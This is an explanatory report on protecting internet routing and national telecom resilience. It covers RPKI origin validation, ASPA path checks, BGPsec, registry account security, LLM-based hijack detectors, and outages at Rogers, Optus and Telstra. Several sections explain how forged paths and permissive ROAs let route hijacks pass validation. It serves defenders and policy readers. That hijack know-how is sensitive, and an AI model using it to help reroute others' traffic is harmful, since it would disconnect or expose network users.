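| Protection | What it does | Relies on slow attackers? | Relies on few attackers? | Relies on unskilled attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin validation | Rejects routes that name the wrong origin | No | No | Partly, because a forged path can pass |
| ASPA | Rejects paths that conflict with networks' lists of providers | No | No | Partly, because some forged paths can pass |
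| Customer filtering | Limits each customer to a list of prefixes | No | Partly, where staff approve the list | Partly, because the list may contain false entries |
| BGP roles | Stop a network from leaking routes by mistake | No | No | Yes, because they guard against mistakes |
| BGPsec | Requires every network on a path to sign it | No | No | No |
| Registry account with only a password | Controls who can change signed records | No | Yes, because more attackers try more stolen passwords | Yes |
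| Alerts that staff must act on | Warn engineers about a suspicious route | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of these protections would stop an intruder who controls an operator's routers from withdrawing the operator's own routes, because a withdrawal contains no false claim for them to detect.

### How origin validation rejects a false route

Take the invented network Alder again, which holds a block of 1,024 addresses, and Birch, which announces 256 of them without permission. Origin validation works as follows:

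1. Alder logs in to its address registry and signs a ROA. This record names Alder as the only network allowed to originate the block, and it allows nobody to announce a smaller part of it.
2. The registry publishes the record on a public server.
3. Other networks run a program called a validator, which regularly downloads all such records, checks their signatures and sends the resulting list to the network's routers.
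4. A router that receives Birch's announcement looks for records that cover those addresses. It finds Alder's, which names a different origin and does not allow a block of 256, so it rejects the route.

The router does this before it looks for the longest match, so Birch gains nothing by announcing a smaller block. A route is "valid" if a record matches it, "invalid" if records cover the addresses but none matches, and "not found" if no record covers the addresses. Routers normally accept "not found" routes, because rejecting them would cut off every network that hasn't published a record.

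If Birch names itself as the origin, its route won't get past a router that checks origins, no matter how fast or how often Birch tries. Birch would have to change Alder's record or forge Alder's signature.

### How many networks use it?

The share of prefixes with a valid record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*. It had grown by three to four percentage points in each of the previous two years. Measured by IPv4 addresses, the share rose from 53.1% to 65.0%, and almost 60% of that gain came from China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* explains that China's national registry began publishing records for the country's major operators in April 2026. Outside China, the share grew by 5.2 points, slightly less than the year before.

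Far fewer networks check routes against these records. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 26.6% of vantage points worldwide supported origin validation in February. Operators usually publish their own records first because this carries little risk. They put off checking other networks' routes because they worry about dropping legitimate traffic.

Even so, invalid routes don't spread far. IPinfo found that a typical invalid prefix was visible to only two of the routers that feed public collectors, compared with 596 for a typical valid prefix and 595 for a typical prefix with no record. A modest number of large transit networks can limit the spread this much, because their checks also protect the networks behind them.

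This comparison probably overstates how well origin validation would contain an attack. Many invalid routes are configuration errors that might not have spread far anyway, and the routers that feed public collectors belong disproportionately to large networks. A more cautious estimate comes from Kentik, which found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. A false route that reached a third of the internet could still divert a lot of traffic, but most networks would keep sending traffic to the right place, and a country under attack would probably stay largely reachable.

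Partial adoption also exposes networks that do check routes, because they may send traffic through a neighbour that accepted the false route. More records would help, and a few organisations could provide many of them. Before the jump in 2026, *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) estimated that action by ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6. It also found that 47% of the IPv4 prefixes without records could get them with minimal technical effort.

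An AI agent could quickly find the prefixes that have no record, but this adds very little to what attackers can already do, because the records are public and anyone who can write a short program could do the same.

### Forged paths and permissive records

Origin validation checks which network a route names as its origin, but it can't check whether that network announced the route. If Birch names Alder as the origin and falsely presents itself as Alder's neighbour, the origin matches Alder's record and the route passes. APNIC (2026) explains that routers may prefer the forged route if its path is shorter than the genuine one. The campaign against Chinese carriers switched to false paths in July 2026, so attackers already know this method and don't need AI to learn it.

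A strict record still limits the damage. Alder's record allows announcements only of the full block of 1,024 addresses, so Birch would have to announce that whole block and compete with Alder's route. Many networks near Alder would keep using the genuine route.

Suppose instead that Alder's record also allows blocks of 256 addresses, although Alder never announces any. Birch could then announce one and falsely list Alder as the origin. The route would pass origin validation, and every router that accepted it would prefer it because it is more specific. The Softaculous hijack passed validation for this reason. Everywan, a network company, found that the record in that case had allowed such small blocks since at least March 2021. It also found that the address holder tightened the record on September 2, 2026, days after the hijack ended.

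APNIC advises address holders to allow smaller blocks only when they need them, and to review their records after every network change. However, strict records can slow the response to an attack. Hetzner twice ended the Softaculous hijack by announcing the same small block itself. Under a stricter record, that announcement would have been invalid until Hetzner updated the record and other networks downloaded the change. The strict record still looks better on balance, because many networks would have rejected the false route from the start.

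### How ASPA checks a path

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is designed to detect forged paths and route leaks. Networks publish signed lists of their transit providers, and routers use these lists to check whether a path fits the commercial relationships between the networks on it.

A normal path climbs from customers to their providers, crosses at most one peering link at the top, and then descends from providers to customers. A path that descends and then climbs again goes through a customer that carries traffic between two of its providers. This usually indicates a leak, and sometimes a forgery.

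Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turn this into a calculation. For each pair of neighbours on a path, the router looks up whether one has listed the other as a provider. The answer is yes, no or "no record". The router then works out U, the longest climb from the origin that the records don't rule out, and D, the longest descent to the router's own end of the path. It counts both in networks. For a path of N networks, the route is invalid if:

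U + D < N

If the route passes this test, the router repeats the sum, counting only the steps that the records confirm. The result is "unknown" if the new total is less than N, and "valid" otherwise. A route from a customer or peer should only have climbed, so D is zero for those routes.

In the invented example below, Alder buys transit from Cedar, and Cedar peers with Hazel. Spruce and Birch are Hazel's customers. Aspen, a small company, buys transit from both Cedar and Hazel and accidentally passes Cedar's routes to Hazel.

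| Path, starting at the origin | Network that checks | U | D | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Cedar, Hazel | Spruce | 2 | 1 | 3 | Valid |
| Alder, Cedar, Aspen, Hazel | Spruce | 2 | 1 | 4 | Invalid, because Aspen leaked the route |
| The same leak, but Cedar has no record | Spruce | 4 | 1 | 4 | Unknown, because the confirmed steps add up to only 3 |
| Alder, Birch | Hazel | 1 | 0 | 2 | Invalid, because Alder did not list Birch as a provider |

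Azimov and colleagues recommend that routers reject invalid routes and treat unknown ones like valid ones. A missing record can therefore let a leak through, but it doesn't block legitimate traffic. In the second row, Spruce catches the leak that Hazel missed, so a network can benefit from ASPA before its provider starts checking.

ASPA can't detect every forged path. APNIC notes that the remaining forgeries depend on gaps in the published records and tend to need longer paths, which makes routers less likely to choose them. More seriously, a provider may be able to deceive its own customers without detection. Azimov and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it would break a contract and the customer could leave. That is reasonable for an honest provider, but the threat of losing customers would not deter an intruder who had taken over the provider's routers.

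Mistakes in the records can also cause harm. If a network forgets to list a provider, others may reject its genuine routes through that provider. Azimov and colleagues recommend listing backup providers in advance, so that the records are in place in an emergency.

### How far ASPA has spread

The number of networks publishing ASPA records rose from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the number had reached 4,136 by November 16, 2026. That is still only about 5% of all networks.

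The effect depends on which networks publish records. Zhang examined 70 networks that had declared they had no transit providers. Eight were large transit networks, and seven of these each appeared on paths to at least 78% of the prefixes in the routing table. Of the 70, 53 appeared on no path, so their records currently have no effect. Of the 15 networks that others most often listed as their providers, nine had no record. If those nine published records, routers could check many more paths.

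ASPA passes most of the robustness test, but it would stop few attacks for now because few networks check paths. APNIC described the level of checking as low in July 2026, although some open-source routing software already supports it and commercial manufacturers have released or are developing their own versions. Three of the five regional address registries let members publish ASPA records, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year. The working group had agreed on the checking rules by August, according to the official page for the document by Azimov and colleagues, but the rules were still a draft in mid-November.

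### Filters, roles and signed paths

An operator can also stop a false route at its source by accepting only an agreed list of prefixes from each customer. In 2008, such a filter at Pakistan Telecom's transit provider could have kept the false YouTube routes from spreading outside Pakistan. The filter works automatically, so an attacker gains no advantage by acting faster.

However, the list may be wrong. Many operators build their filters from public routing databases, and attackers put false entries in those databases before the Celer Bridge theft and during the campaign against Chinese carriers. Operators can reduce this risk by comparing database entries with signed RPKI records. The attacker who hijacked LACNIC's addresses used forged documents to become a customer. AI could make convincing paperwork easier to produce, which would put more pressure on staff who check applications one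 at a time.

A standard published in November 2026 makes it easier to detect tampering when one routing database copies another. According to Domain Brief's *Zwei neue RFCs sichern Routing-Datenbanken und RPKI-Zertifikate besser ab*, the most common older method did not check whether the data were authentic, while the new one includes a signed list of checksums. The checksums can show that a copy matches the original, but not that the original entry was true.

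Large carriers use another filter, called Peerlock, to protect each other from leaks. Their engineers manually arrange which networks may carry whose routes. Azimov and colleagues describe this as laborious and intend ASPA to replace it with an automatic check that smaller networks can use too.

The BGP role checks in the RFC 9234 standard guard against accidental leaks. When two routers connect, each sends its role, which is the other's customer, provider or peer. If the roles don't fit together, the routers refuse the connection. They also mark routes that should go only to customers, so that a router can keep itself from passing one to a provider. ASPA can't do this, because it checks only what other networks have already done. An intruder who controls a router could turn the role checks off, so they fail the robustness test. They are still worth using, since accidents have caused most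 of the largest leaks.

BGPsec is the only protection in the table that passes all three parts of the test. Each network signs the path so far, together with the name of the next network, so Birch couldn't pretend to be Alder's neighbour without a signature from Alder that named Birch. BGPsec doesn't detect leaks, because a network that leaks a route can sign it truthfully. Azimov and colleagues therefore consider BGPsec a complement to ASPA.

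Hardly any networks use BGPsec. Its signatures are lost when a route passes through a network that doesn't support it, so an early adopter gets little benefit unless its neighbours adopt it too. BGPsec also requires routers to create and check many more signatures. ASPA offers weaker guarantees, but two networks that aren't neighbours can benefit from it, so it is much more likely to spread.

Many operators have also joined the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary programme. Members promise to filter false routes, block traffic with fake source addresses, keep their contact details up to date and publish their routing information. Attackers can ignore the norms, so the protection MANRS offers depends on the filters its members install.

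There is some evidence that routing security commitments such as MANRS help. Kentik notes that China Telecom was involved in several major leaks between 2010 and 2019 and joined MANRS in late 2020, and that no major leak has involved a Chinese telecom company since. But origin validation became much more common during the same years, and one company's record isn't enough to tell how much joining MANRS contributed.

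### What if someone attacks the records?

Origin validation gives operators a new thing to protect, the registry accounts used to sign records. To sign a record through ARIN, the address registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, an address holder needs an online account linked to someone with authority over the addresses. Anyone who takes over a registry account could make genuine routes invalid, as an intruder did at Orange España with a stolen password. Kentik (2025) describes that attack as the first time anyone had used origin validation to cause an outage.

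A password alone would not reliably stop automated attackers. Software can keep trying stolen passwords on many accounts, and one success may be enough. The second login step and change alerts that could have helped Orange España would remove much of that advantage. Operators could also require two people to approve any change that would invalidate a route they currently announce.

Registries are working to secure their own systems. ARIN (2026) announced in April that its 2026 security audit would expand to cover RPKI and its members' online accounts. An audit can confirm that a registry follows its security procedures, but it can't guarantee that its software has no faults. In October 2025, a fault in ARIN's RPKI service affected one customer, according to ARIN's *Public Incident Report* (2025). ARIN fixed the code and added more checks.

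The signatures ultimately depend on top-level certificates called trust anchors. Registries reissue these regularly but can't revoke the old ones, some of which had lifetimes of up to 100 years. Domain Brief explains that an attacker might therefore get a validator to accept an outdated one. Another standard published in November 2026 requires validators to prefer the most recently issued certificate.

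The records also have to reach the routers. According to APNIC, at the end of 2025 they came from 60 publication servers and 49,721 certification authorities, which can sign them. Excluding one unusual authority that distorted the totals, the time needed to process all the records grew by 25% during the year. Each operator then runs its own validator, and Mukherjee (2026) warns in *Your Router Trusts Its Validator. But Who's Watching the Validator?* that this step often fails silently.

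A missing record usually does less immediate harm than a false one. Some address holders run their own certification authority. The monitoring site *Norway RPKI* explains that if the authority's server stops working, their records expire and their routes lose protection. Other networks then get the result "not found" but normally keep accepting the routes, so users stay online. A false record can disconnect users, and Kentik reports that a mistake in a new record once caused a national outage of North Korea's tiny internet.

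Operators are safest if they run validators from at least two developers and have an alarm that alerts them when the validators disagree or stop updating. This protects against a fault in one program, but not against a false record that the registry has correctly signed.

### Can AI detect false routes?

Detection could catch some of the forged paths and leaks that the automatic checks miss. Researchers have had trouble testing it because they had few confirmed incidents. Earlier studies used at most 18 confirmed incidents, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

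The researchers looked for more hijacks and leaks in 13 mailing lists where network operators discuss problems, with archives going back more than three decades. Three language models processed whole email threads, classified whether each described a hijack or leak, and extracted details such as the networks, prefixes and times. The researchers flagged any disagreements between the models. This produced 244 possible incidents. Two experts checked them against the original discussions and confirmed 232, in about 32 hours of work.

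An existing detector called BEAM had found all 18 incidents in its original test, but its accuracy on the larger collection was 57.67%. Liu and colleagues think it had been fitted too closely to a small set of familiar cases.

They then built their own detector, RouteLLM, from a small open-weight language model. They changed how the model splits up text to keep network numbers and paths intact, and trained it on business relationships between networks and on normal and abnormal announcements. For each route it examines, RouteLLM looks up who had announced the prefix before and which signed records existed at that moment.

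The researchers trained RouteLLM on 170 incidents, tested it on 79 others, and repeated this with five random splits. The table shows the average results for whole incidents.

| Measure | RouteLLM | BEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 56.1% |
| Share of incidents missed | 12.1% | 40.8% |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 21.3% |

RouteLLM's accuracy on individual routing messages was 94.65%, compared with 56.18% for the best other system. General-purpose models without special training did poorly, but the study used ones from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how well current models would do.

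RouteLLM is clearly better than the older systems on this collection, but it may do less well in practice. The incidents were split at random into training and test sets, so the model could train on later incidents and be tested on earlier ones. The underlying language model's original training data may also have included reports of some incidents, since the mailing lists are public. The collection contains only incidents that an operator noticed and reported, which are probably easier to detect than those nobody noticed.

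It is also unclear how many false alarms RouteLLM would produce, because the paper's figures conflict. For individual messages, the paper reports a false positive rate of 2.15% and about 1,000 normal messages for each abnormal one. At that ratio, there would be more than 20 false alarms per abnormal message, so only about 4% of alarms would be real. But the paper also reports that about 90% of alarms were real. Which figure is right would determine whether an operator could use the system.

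An earlier system, BGPShield, instead uses a language model to help measure how similar networks are. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Topology to Behavioral Semantics*, wrote a description of each network, including its size, country and business relationships. The model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar networks. When a route changes, BGPShield compares the networks on the old and new paths and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

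BGPShield detected every reported incident in 16 real-world datasets, while BEAM detected 81%. On average, fewer than 5% of BGPShield's alarms were false. Three of the incidents happened after the release of the language models it used, so the models couldn't have learned about them in training. BGPShield can also add a new network in under a second, while BEAM needed an average of 65 hours of retraining. But BEAM also had a perfect score on a small collection of incidents before it did badly on a larger one. BGPShield needs to be tested on the 232 new incidents to find out whether it has the same problem.

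In *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?*, Giaconia, Tran and colleagues (2025) showed in simulations that attackers can mislead detectors that rely on public routing data. They recommend adding private data from operators' own routers and checking suspicious changes through other channels. Companies can also keep the details of their detectors secret, although this makes the detectors harder for outside researchers to test. Private data helped only a little in the simulations, so the researchers see cryptographic protection of the whole path as the long-term answer.

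Detection also has to lead to action. Softaculous knew about its hijack for hours before Hetzner stopped it, and a better detector would not have shortened that delay. Rejecting suspicious routes automatically would be faster, but each false alarm could disconnect someone. A reasonable compromise is to automate actions that do little harm if they are wrong, such as alerting every affected network at once or preparing a replacement route for an engineer to approve.

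### Which problems remain?

*BGP Vortex* (Stöger, ETH Zurich, 2026) describes a kind of routing instability that none of these protections addresses and that could in theory affect up to 96% of networks. Operators can limit how often routers send updates and temporarily suppress routes that keep changing, but this only slows the instability and can block legitimate routes. Stöger and his colleagues propose checking operators' routing policies against known rules for stability, which would deal with the cause. In the long run, they suggest considering a new routing system with built-in security, such as SCION, though this would require far more change than any protection in the table.

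According to a review of 15 years of research, summarised in a notice to network operators (Davies, 2026, *New on RIPE Labs*), cryptographic validation does not cover four major classes of routing attack. Wider use of ROAs and ASPA will therefore make attacks harder, but networks will still need engineers who can recognise and fix a routing problem.

### Do operators have to use these protections?

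The United States has moved away from broad security rules for telecom networks. In June 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that broadband providers write plans for securing BGP and that the nine largest report their progress every quarter. No final rule appears to have followed. In November 2025, the FCC (2025) reversed an earlier ruling on telecom cybersecurity and said it preferred targeted rules, such as security plans for undersea cable operators, to "inflexible and ambiguous requirements". In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) issued a decision on whether the FCC should have submitted the reversal to Congress as a rule.

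In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires telecom operators to manage security risks, and each member state sets the details in national law. A European Commission regulation from October 2024 adds technical requirements for related businesses, such as cloud and domain name providers. These businesses must follow best practices for routing security, but the regulation does not require RPKI or any other specific method.

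Many operators would rather decide for themselves how quickly to adopt these protections, partly because of practical obstacles. APNIC lists old systems for setting up customers, incomplete checks among those customers, and the risk of rejecting genuine routes. The last concern is fair, because 2% of IPv4 routes were invalid in February 2026 and many of those were honest mistakes. But rejecting them would probably do little damage, judging by IPinfo's figures. In one country, 28.2% of IPv4 prefixes were invalid, but these made up only 0.057% of its addresses after IPinfo accounted for how widely each route had spread. Operators can also start by recording which routes they would have rejected, as APNIC recommends, and fix the problems before they block anything.

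The other concern is that RPKI gives registries influence over whether the rest of the internet accepts an operator's routes, and a court or government might press a registry to use it. Operators have raised this objection since RPKI's early years, and Orange España's outage showed how much damage a changed record can do. An operator can run its own certification authority, but the registry still issues the certificate that authority depends on. Operators could reasonably ask for advance notice and a right of appeal before a registry revokes anything.

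China's rollout shows that a national registry can get records published for most of a country's addresses within months. However, publishing records does not make operators check other networks' routes, and a rule that only counted records would not measure whether they do. Such a rule could also reward permissive records, since the one that let the Softaculous hijack through would have counted as full compliance.

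## What keeps a country connected when an operator fails or is compromised?

Routing checks protect networks from each other's false announcements, but they don't help an operator whose own routers have crashed or whose equipment an intruder controls. The effect on customers then depends on how much a single mistake or stolen account can disable and how quickly engineers can regain access to the equipment. If regaining access takes hours, customers need another way to connect.

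### Controls inside an operator

The usual second login step is a code from a phone, which an attacker can trick someone into typing into a fake site. A phishing-resistant login instead uses a cryptographic key that stays on the employee's device and works only with the genuine site, so the employee can't be tricked into giving it away. Either kind of second step would probably have stopped the intruder who used a leaked password at Orange España, and the management account that Salt Typhoon controlled reportedly had neither. Trying stolen passwords faster doesn't help an attacker get past a key. An attacker might still take over a computer that is already logged in, or persuade a help desk to replace a supposedly lost key. AI could make the request to the help desk more convincing.

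Isolating the management network limits what an intruder can do after breaking in. Xona Partners advises all operators to separate it, physically and logically, from the network that carries customers' traffic. At Rogers, engineers lost their management network along with the core. Isolation would also have hindered the intruders at Kyivstar, who worked their way from an employee's account to the company's central directory. An attacker's speed is little help if the two networks have no connection between them, but staff tend to add exceptions to the separation over the years, and an agent can search for one much faster than a person can. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a single misconfigured router gave the agents such an opening. Operators therefore need to keep testing the separation, and they can use their own agents to do it.

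Engineers also need an emergency path to their equipment that works when the main network doesn't. On the morning of the Rogers outage, staff took more than two hours to reach the operations centre, and nearly five hours passed before the company sent other operators' SIM cards to remote sites. Rogers has since bought backup connections from other companies for its operations centre and other critical sites. An emergency path helps against any attacker because it lets engineers respond faster. Attackers could also try to get in through it, so it needs a login at least as strong as the normal one.

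Requiring two people to approve a change gives a second engineer the chance to notice a mistake, such as Rogers staff's deletion of a filter. Rogers had skipped its extra approval step because the earlier stages of the upgrade went well, but those stages involved different changes, so their success was poor evidence that deleting the filter was safe.

Under the same rule, an intruder needs more than one stolen account. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one administrator's account. The chance of taking over two is 1% if the accounts are independent, but still about 10% if one directory controls both. Faster attackers weaken this control somewhat, because people who have to approve many urgent changes may stop reading them.

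Staged changes with automatic reversal need less attention from staff. The operator tries a change on a few routers first, and each router restores its old settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a set time. An engineer who has lost contact with the router can't confirm, so the router undoes the change. Rogers had not set up automatic reversal, although Xona Partners found it unclear whether it would have helped on the routers where staff made the mistake. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and technicians at first concentrated on the wrong routers. Automatic reversal works at machine speed, but it mainly protects against errors, because an intruder with an administrator's rights could confirm a harmful change.

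Offline backups let an operator recover from the kind of destruction Kyivstar suffered. An intruder can't remotely wipe copies of software, router settings and customer records that have no network connection, however fast the attack is. Restoring systems from those copies is still slow. If it took four staff-hours to rebuild and check one server, a team of 50 would need about 40 hours without a break to restore 500 servers. Backups made after the break-in may also contain the intruder's software, so operators need to keep older copies.

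### Have the reforms after Rogers and Optus worked?

Rogers's core routers now limit how much routing information they accept, and its incident staff have backup phones on other networks. Its most expensive reform is to give mobile services a separate core from home internet and landlines. A filing with Canada's Competition Tribunal puts the cost at $286 million, or about $24 for each of the 12 million customers who lost service. Xona Partners expects the split to stop one fault from disabling all services, unless Rogers makes the same faulty upgrade to both cores at once. Two cores also cost more to run and are harder to manage.

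Rogers wrote in a July 2026 letter that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations and that they were still effective. The letter is listed under *General Information* in the public log of outage documents kept by the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator. Rogers appears to have had no comparable outage since 2022, but this is weak evidence that the changes worked. An operator with a 10% chance of such an outage each year would still have about a two-in-three chance of going four years without one.

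Canada's other operators could also have learned from Rogers' 2022 outage, but in 2025 hundreds of thousands of Bell customers in Ontario and Quebec lost service for nearly two hours after an update affected some of the company's routers, according to the radio station CJME. Rogers took more than six hours to tell the CRTC about its outage. Operators must now report a major outage to the regulator within two hours, according to The Canadian Press' *CRTC launches study to help Canadians find information about cellphone coverage gaps* (2026).

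Most technical measures remain voluntary. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2025), which represents the operators, argues that this is normal. It cites an official comparison of several countries, in which binding rules mostly covered universal service, emergency calls, cybersecurity and outage reporting.

Australia concentrated on emergency calls. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from the Department of Infrastructure's *Review into the Optus outage of 8 November 2023*. One was to appoint a custodian for Triple Zero, the national emergency number. The law that gave the custodian formal powers took effect on October 31, 2025, almost two years after the outage. Six weeks before that law took effect, another Optus outage blocked emergency calls. Only 66 of the 605 phone numbers involved switched to another network, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did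 not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

Phones are supposed to make emergency calls over any network that works. But a phone may not switch if it still receives a signal from its own operator's tower, even when the tower has lost contact with the core network. Many Rogers customers had this problem in 2022. Operators can fix it by "wilting" the towers, which means turning them off so that phones look for another network. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary inquiry, stronger rules on wilting took effect on November 1, 2025.

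The Australian operator Telstra had a national mobile outage on July 8, 2026. Its chief executive, Vicki Brady, said in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* that technicians had restarted a server that keeps the network's clocks in step, and that it came back with the wrong date. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reported that the date was in 2006, which made security certificates invalid and stopped devices from registering. The fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions at its peak. Telstra isolated the server after a little over four hours, and most services were working by 10 a.m.

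Telstra had similar servers in three cities, but the spares didn't help because the faulty server was still running and other equipment accepted its date as plausible. Spare machines protect a network much less when a machine keeps sending bad information than when it stops. An intruder could make a machine send bad information as easily as a fault could. An external investigation found unclear ownership of the timing system, too little expertise and weak control of changes, according to Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*.

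Telstra counted 59,321 emergency calls that connected during the outage and 611 that failed, or about 1%. Rival networks carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than usual. In an earlier count of 604 failed calls, 172 callers then got through on a rival network. Telstra and the police followed up the failed calls, and nobody reported serious harm.

These results look much better than those from September 2025, but the two outages aren't directly comparable. Telstra's network was still partly working, so most callers never needed to switch, and the outage was a poor test of whether an operator that had lost its whole core would promptly turn off thousands of towers. Further changes may follow. *Telstra outage highlights why reliability must be uplifted* (2026), from ACCAN, Australia's main consumer body for telecoms, calls for enforceable reliability standards. A government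 review of emergency-call law is due by March 2027, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review*.

### Roaming onto a competitor's network

Emergency roaming lets customers of a failed operator make ordinary calls as well as emergency ones, send texts and sometimes use data on a competitor's network. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has published model rules for it (ITU, 2026). Under these rules, the host operator has to start within two hours of a request and can charge the failed operator only its direct costs. Customers pay nothing extra, and operators test the arrangement every year. The host doesn't have to add capacity and can restrict video. It can refuse altogether if its own customers' service would suffer or if it has security concerns.

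Capacity seriously limits roaming when the failed operator is large. In the invented country, Larch serves 60% of users and two smaller operators serve the rest. If Larch failed and all its users roamed, the other two would have 2.5 times their usual number of users. Calls and texts might fit, but normal data use almost certainly would not. Roaming therefore works best when the failed operator is small or the outage covers a small area.

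The record so far fits this. Canada's operators signed a roaming agreement two months after the Rogers outage. The CRTC's *Rapports sur l'itinérance en cas d'urgence et l'assistance mutuelle*, a log of operators' reports on emergency roaming and mutual assistance, has several entries from March to June 2026, all for local incidents. The stated causes are cable theft, a rodent that damaged cables inside a TELUS building, and a truck that tore down overhead lines.

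Roaming is also harder to provide when a core fails. The host network normally checks a visiting phone against the home operator's customer database, which is part of the core. If the database is down, full roaming may be impossible. Japan has developed a fallback that allows only emergency calls, and the emergency services can't call the phone back. ITU reports that existing phones did not support it and that compatible ones were expected after spring 2026. Canada's regulator has told operators to publish what they learn from the first core failure that requires them to turn off towers. CRTC (2025) describes such failures as rare.

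Most of these limits would have applied to Kyivstar's outage. The intruders had damaged its core network, its customers made up more than half the population, and competitors would have had to decide whether it was safe to connect to a hacked network.

Australia is testing roaming for use during bushfires, floods and severe weather, but its operators have not agreed on when to activate it, according to iTnews' *Feds and telcos tell customers 000 camp-on delays can last up to...*. Emergency calls can also be slow to switch networks. A public campaign therefore tells callers to hang up and retry if a call doesn't connect within about five seconds, then wait on the line for up to 60 seconds while the phone finds another network.

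Some people want roaming to be permanent. In The New Daily's *What is mobile domestic roaming?* (2026), the engineer Mark Gregory argues that this would let phones move to a competitor without waiting for anyone to declare an emergency. Australia's competition regulator rejected the idea in 2017 because it expected little benefit to competition and thought prices might rise in rural areas. Gregory responds that New Zealand and Canada have required domestic roaming for years, and that Canadian operators kept investing. Permanent roaming would remove the delay, but not the problems with capacity and customer databases. It might also lead operators to build fewer overlapping towers, which would leave phones with fewer alternatives when a network failed.

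Organisations that need uninterrupted service can buy a second connection themselves. After the Telstra outage, the entrepreneur Bevan Slattery argued that many businesses had built critical systems around a single mobile network, according to another edition of TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*. This is a fair criticism of a payment company or a railway, but households can't all be expected to pay for two phone plans.

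### Spare routes out of the country

Roaming can't replace a broken international cable or a failed transit provider. For those, a country needs spare capacity on other links. Suppose that its traffic at the busiest hour is T, that it has n equal links, and that it wants to survive the loss of any k of them. The total capacity it has to buy is:

Total = T × n / (n − k)

To survive the loss of one link, a country with two equal links needs total capacity of twice its peak traffic, while a country with five needs only 1.25 times. If two of the five cables come ashore at the same site, one accident could break both, and planning for that raises the total to 1.67 times the peak. Adding links therefore reduces the spare capacity needed, but shared landing sites cancel much of the saving. These figures leave out the cost of building each cable, which may be too high for a small island.

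The same calculation applies to transit providers, as long as they don't depend on the same network further upstream. Local exchange points reduce T by keeping domestic traffic off the international links. These measures work before anyone reacts if the capacity is already in place and routers can move traffic to it automatically. Pakistan's remaining links kept it online this way during its cable fault in November 2026.

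Undersea communications cables are slow to repair. *Submarine cable resilience* (Huston, 2026) puts their total length at about 1.5 million km worldwide. A repair ship has to load spare cable, sail to the break, lift both ends and join in a new section. If four cables break at the same time and one ship needs ten days for each, the last comes back after 40 days. Paying to keep a ship on standby nearby shortens the first repair, but the other cables still have to wait their turn. Faster hacking doesn't change how long these repairs take.

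Satellites can restore some connectivity, as they did in Tonga in 2022. Xona Partners recommends them as a backup for operators' remote sites and suggests satellite-to-phone links for emergency calls. The main constraint is capacity. If a country normally used 500 gigabits per second of international capacity and could get 10 by satellite, it would have 2% of its usual capacity. That could carry messages, payments and hospital traffic if operators gave them priority, but it could not carry everyone's video.

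### Rehearsing the response

Many of these arrangements depend on people reaching each other quickly. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), a request for help counts only once the struggling operator has reached someone at the other company by phone. The memorandum therefore requires each contact to list a number on another operator's network, and the operators test the contact list every six months.

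On October 20, 2025, more than 130 people from Australian operators, emergency services and governments talked through a simulated national outage. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025), they agreed to make key staff available at all hours, give them more than one means of contact, and arrange mutual assistance between operators. The Triple Zero Custodian's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the operators were still working on the mutual assistance arrangements three months later.

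The exercise also covered a conference call that any participant can start when emergency calls are at risk. Telstra held 18 of these conference calls during its outage, but the first came three hours after it had detected the fault. A discussion can improve coordination, but it can't show whether engineers can diagnose a fault or restart a failed core network. To test that, operators need to practise on equipment that behaves like the real network.

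### Install the fix or test it first?

An operator that learns of a flaw in its equipment can install the fix immediately or test it first, and either choice can lead to an outage. Bell's outage followed an update, while Telstra's might not have happened if the company had installed one. Telstra received a notice about its timing equipment in 2022 and a reminder in January 2026. It had judged the update unnecessary because the server took the date from another source. In October 2025, staff made the server rely on the part that needed the update, but Telstra didn't properly document the change or reassess the risk.

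A simple model shows when waiting makes sense. Let a be the daily chance that someone exploits the flaw, d the number of days needed for testing, and r₀ and r₁ the chances that the update causes an outage without and with testing. If H is the harm from an attack divided by the harm from a bad update, the operator should wait when:

d × a × H < r₀ − r₁

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing a fix takes ten days and cuts the chance of a bad update from 3% to 0.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day and an attack would do as much harm as a bad update, waiting adds about a 1% chance of attack, so testing is worthwhile. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.5%, the added risk is about 5%, and the operator should install the fix now. The operator should also install it now if the daily chance stays at 0.1% but an attack would do three times as much harm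 as a bad update. That is plausible, because the attack on Kyivstar left customers offline for days, while Bell's bad update did so for two hours. Real operators rarely know the daily chance of an attack with any precision.

AI helps attackers here because it raises a. Ericsson's security chief told Sabin that most security practices assumed people could find flaws only so fast. Operators can reduce d by automating tests, and they can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few routers first. They can also lower a by isolating the management plane, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a control system without a way to reach it. Isolation therefore gives operators time to test the fix.

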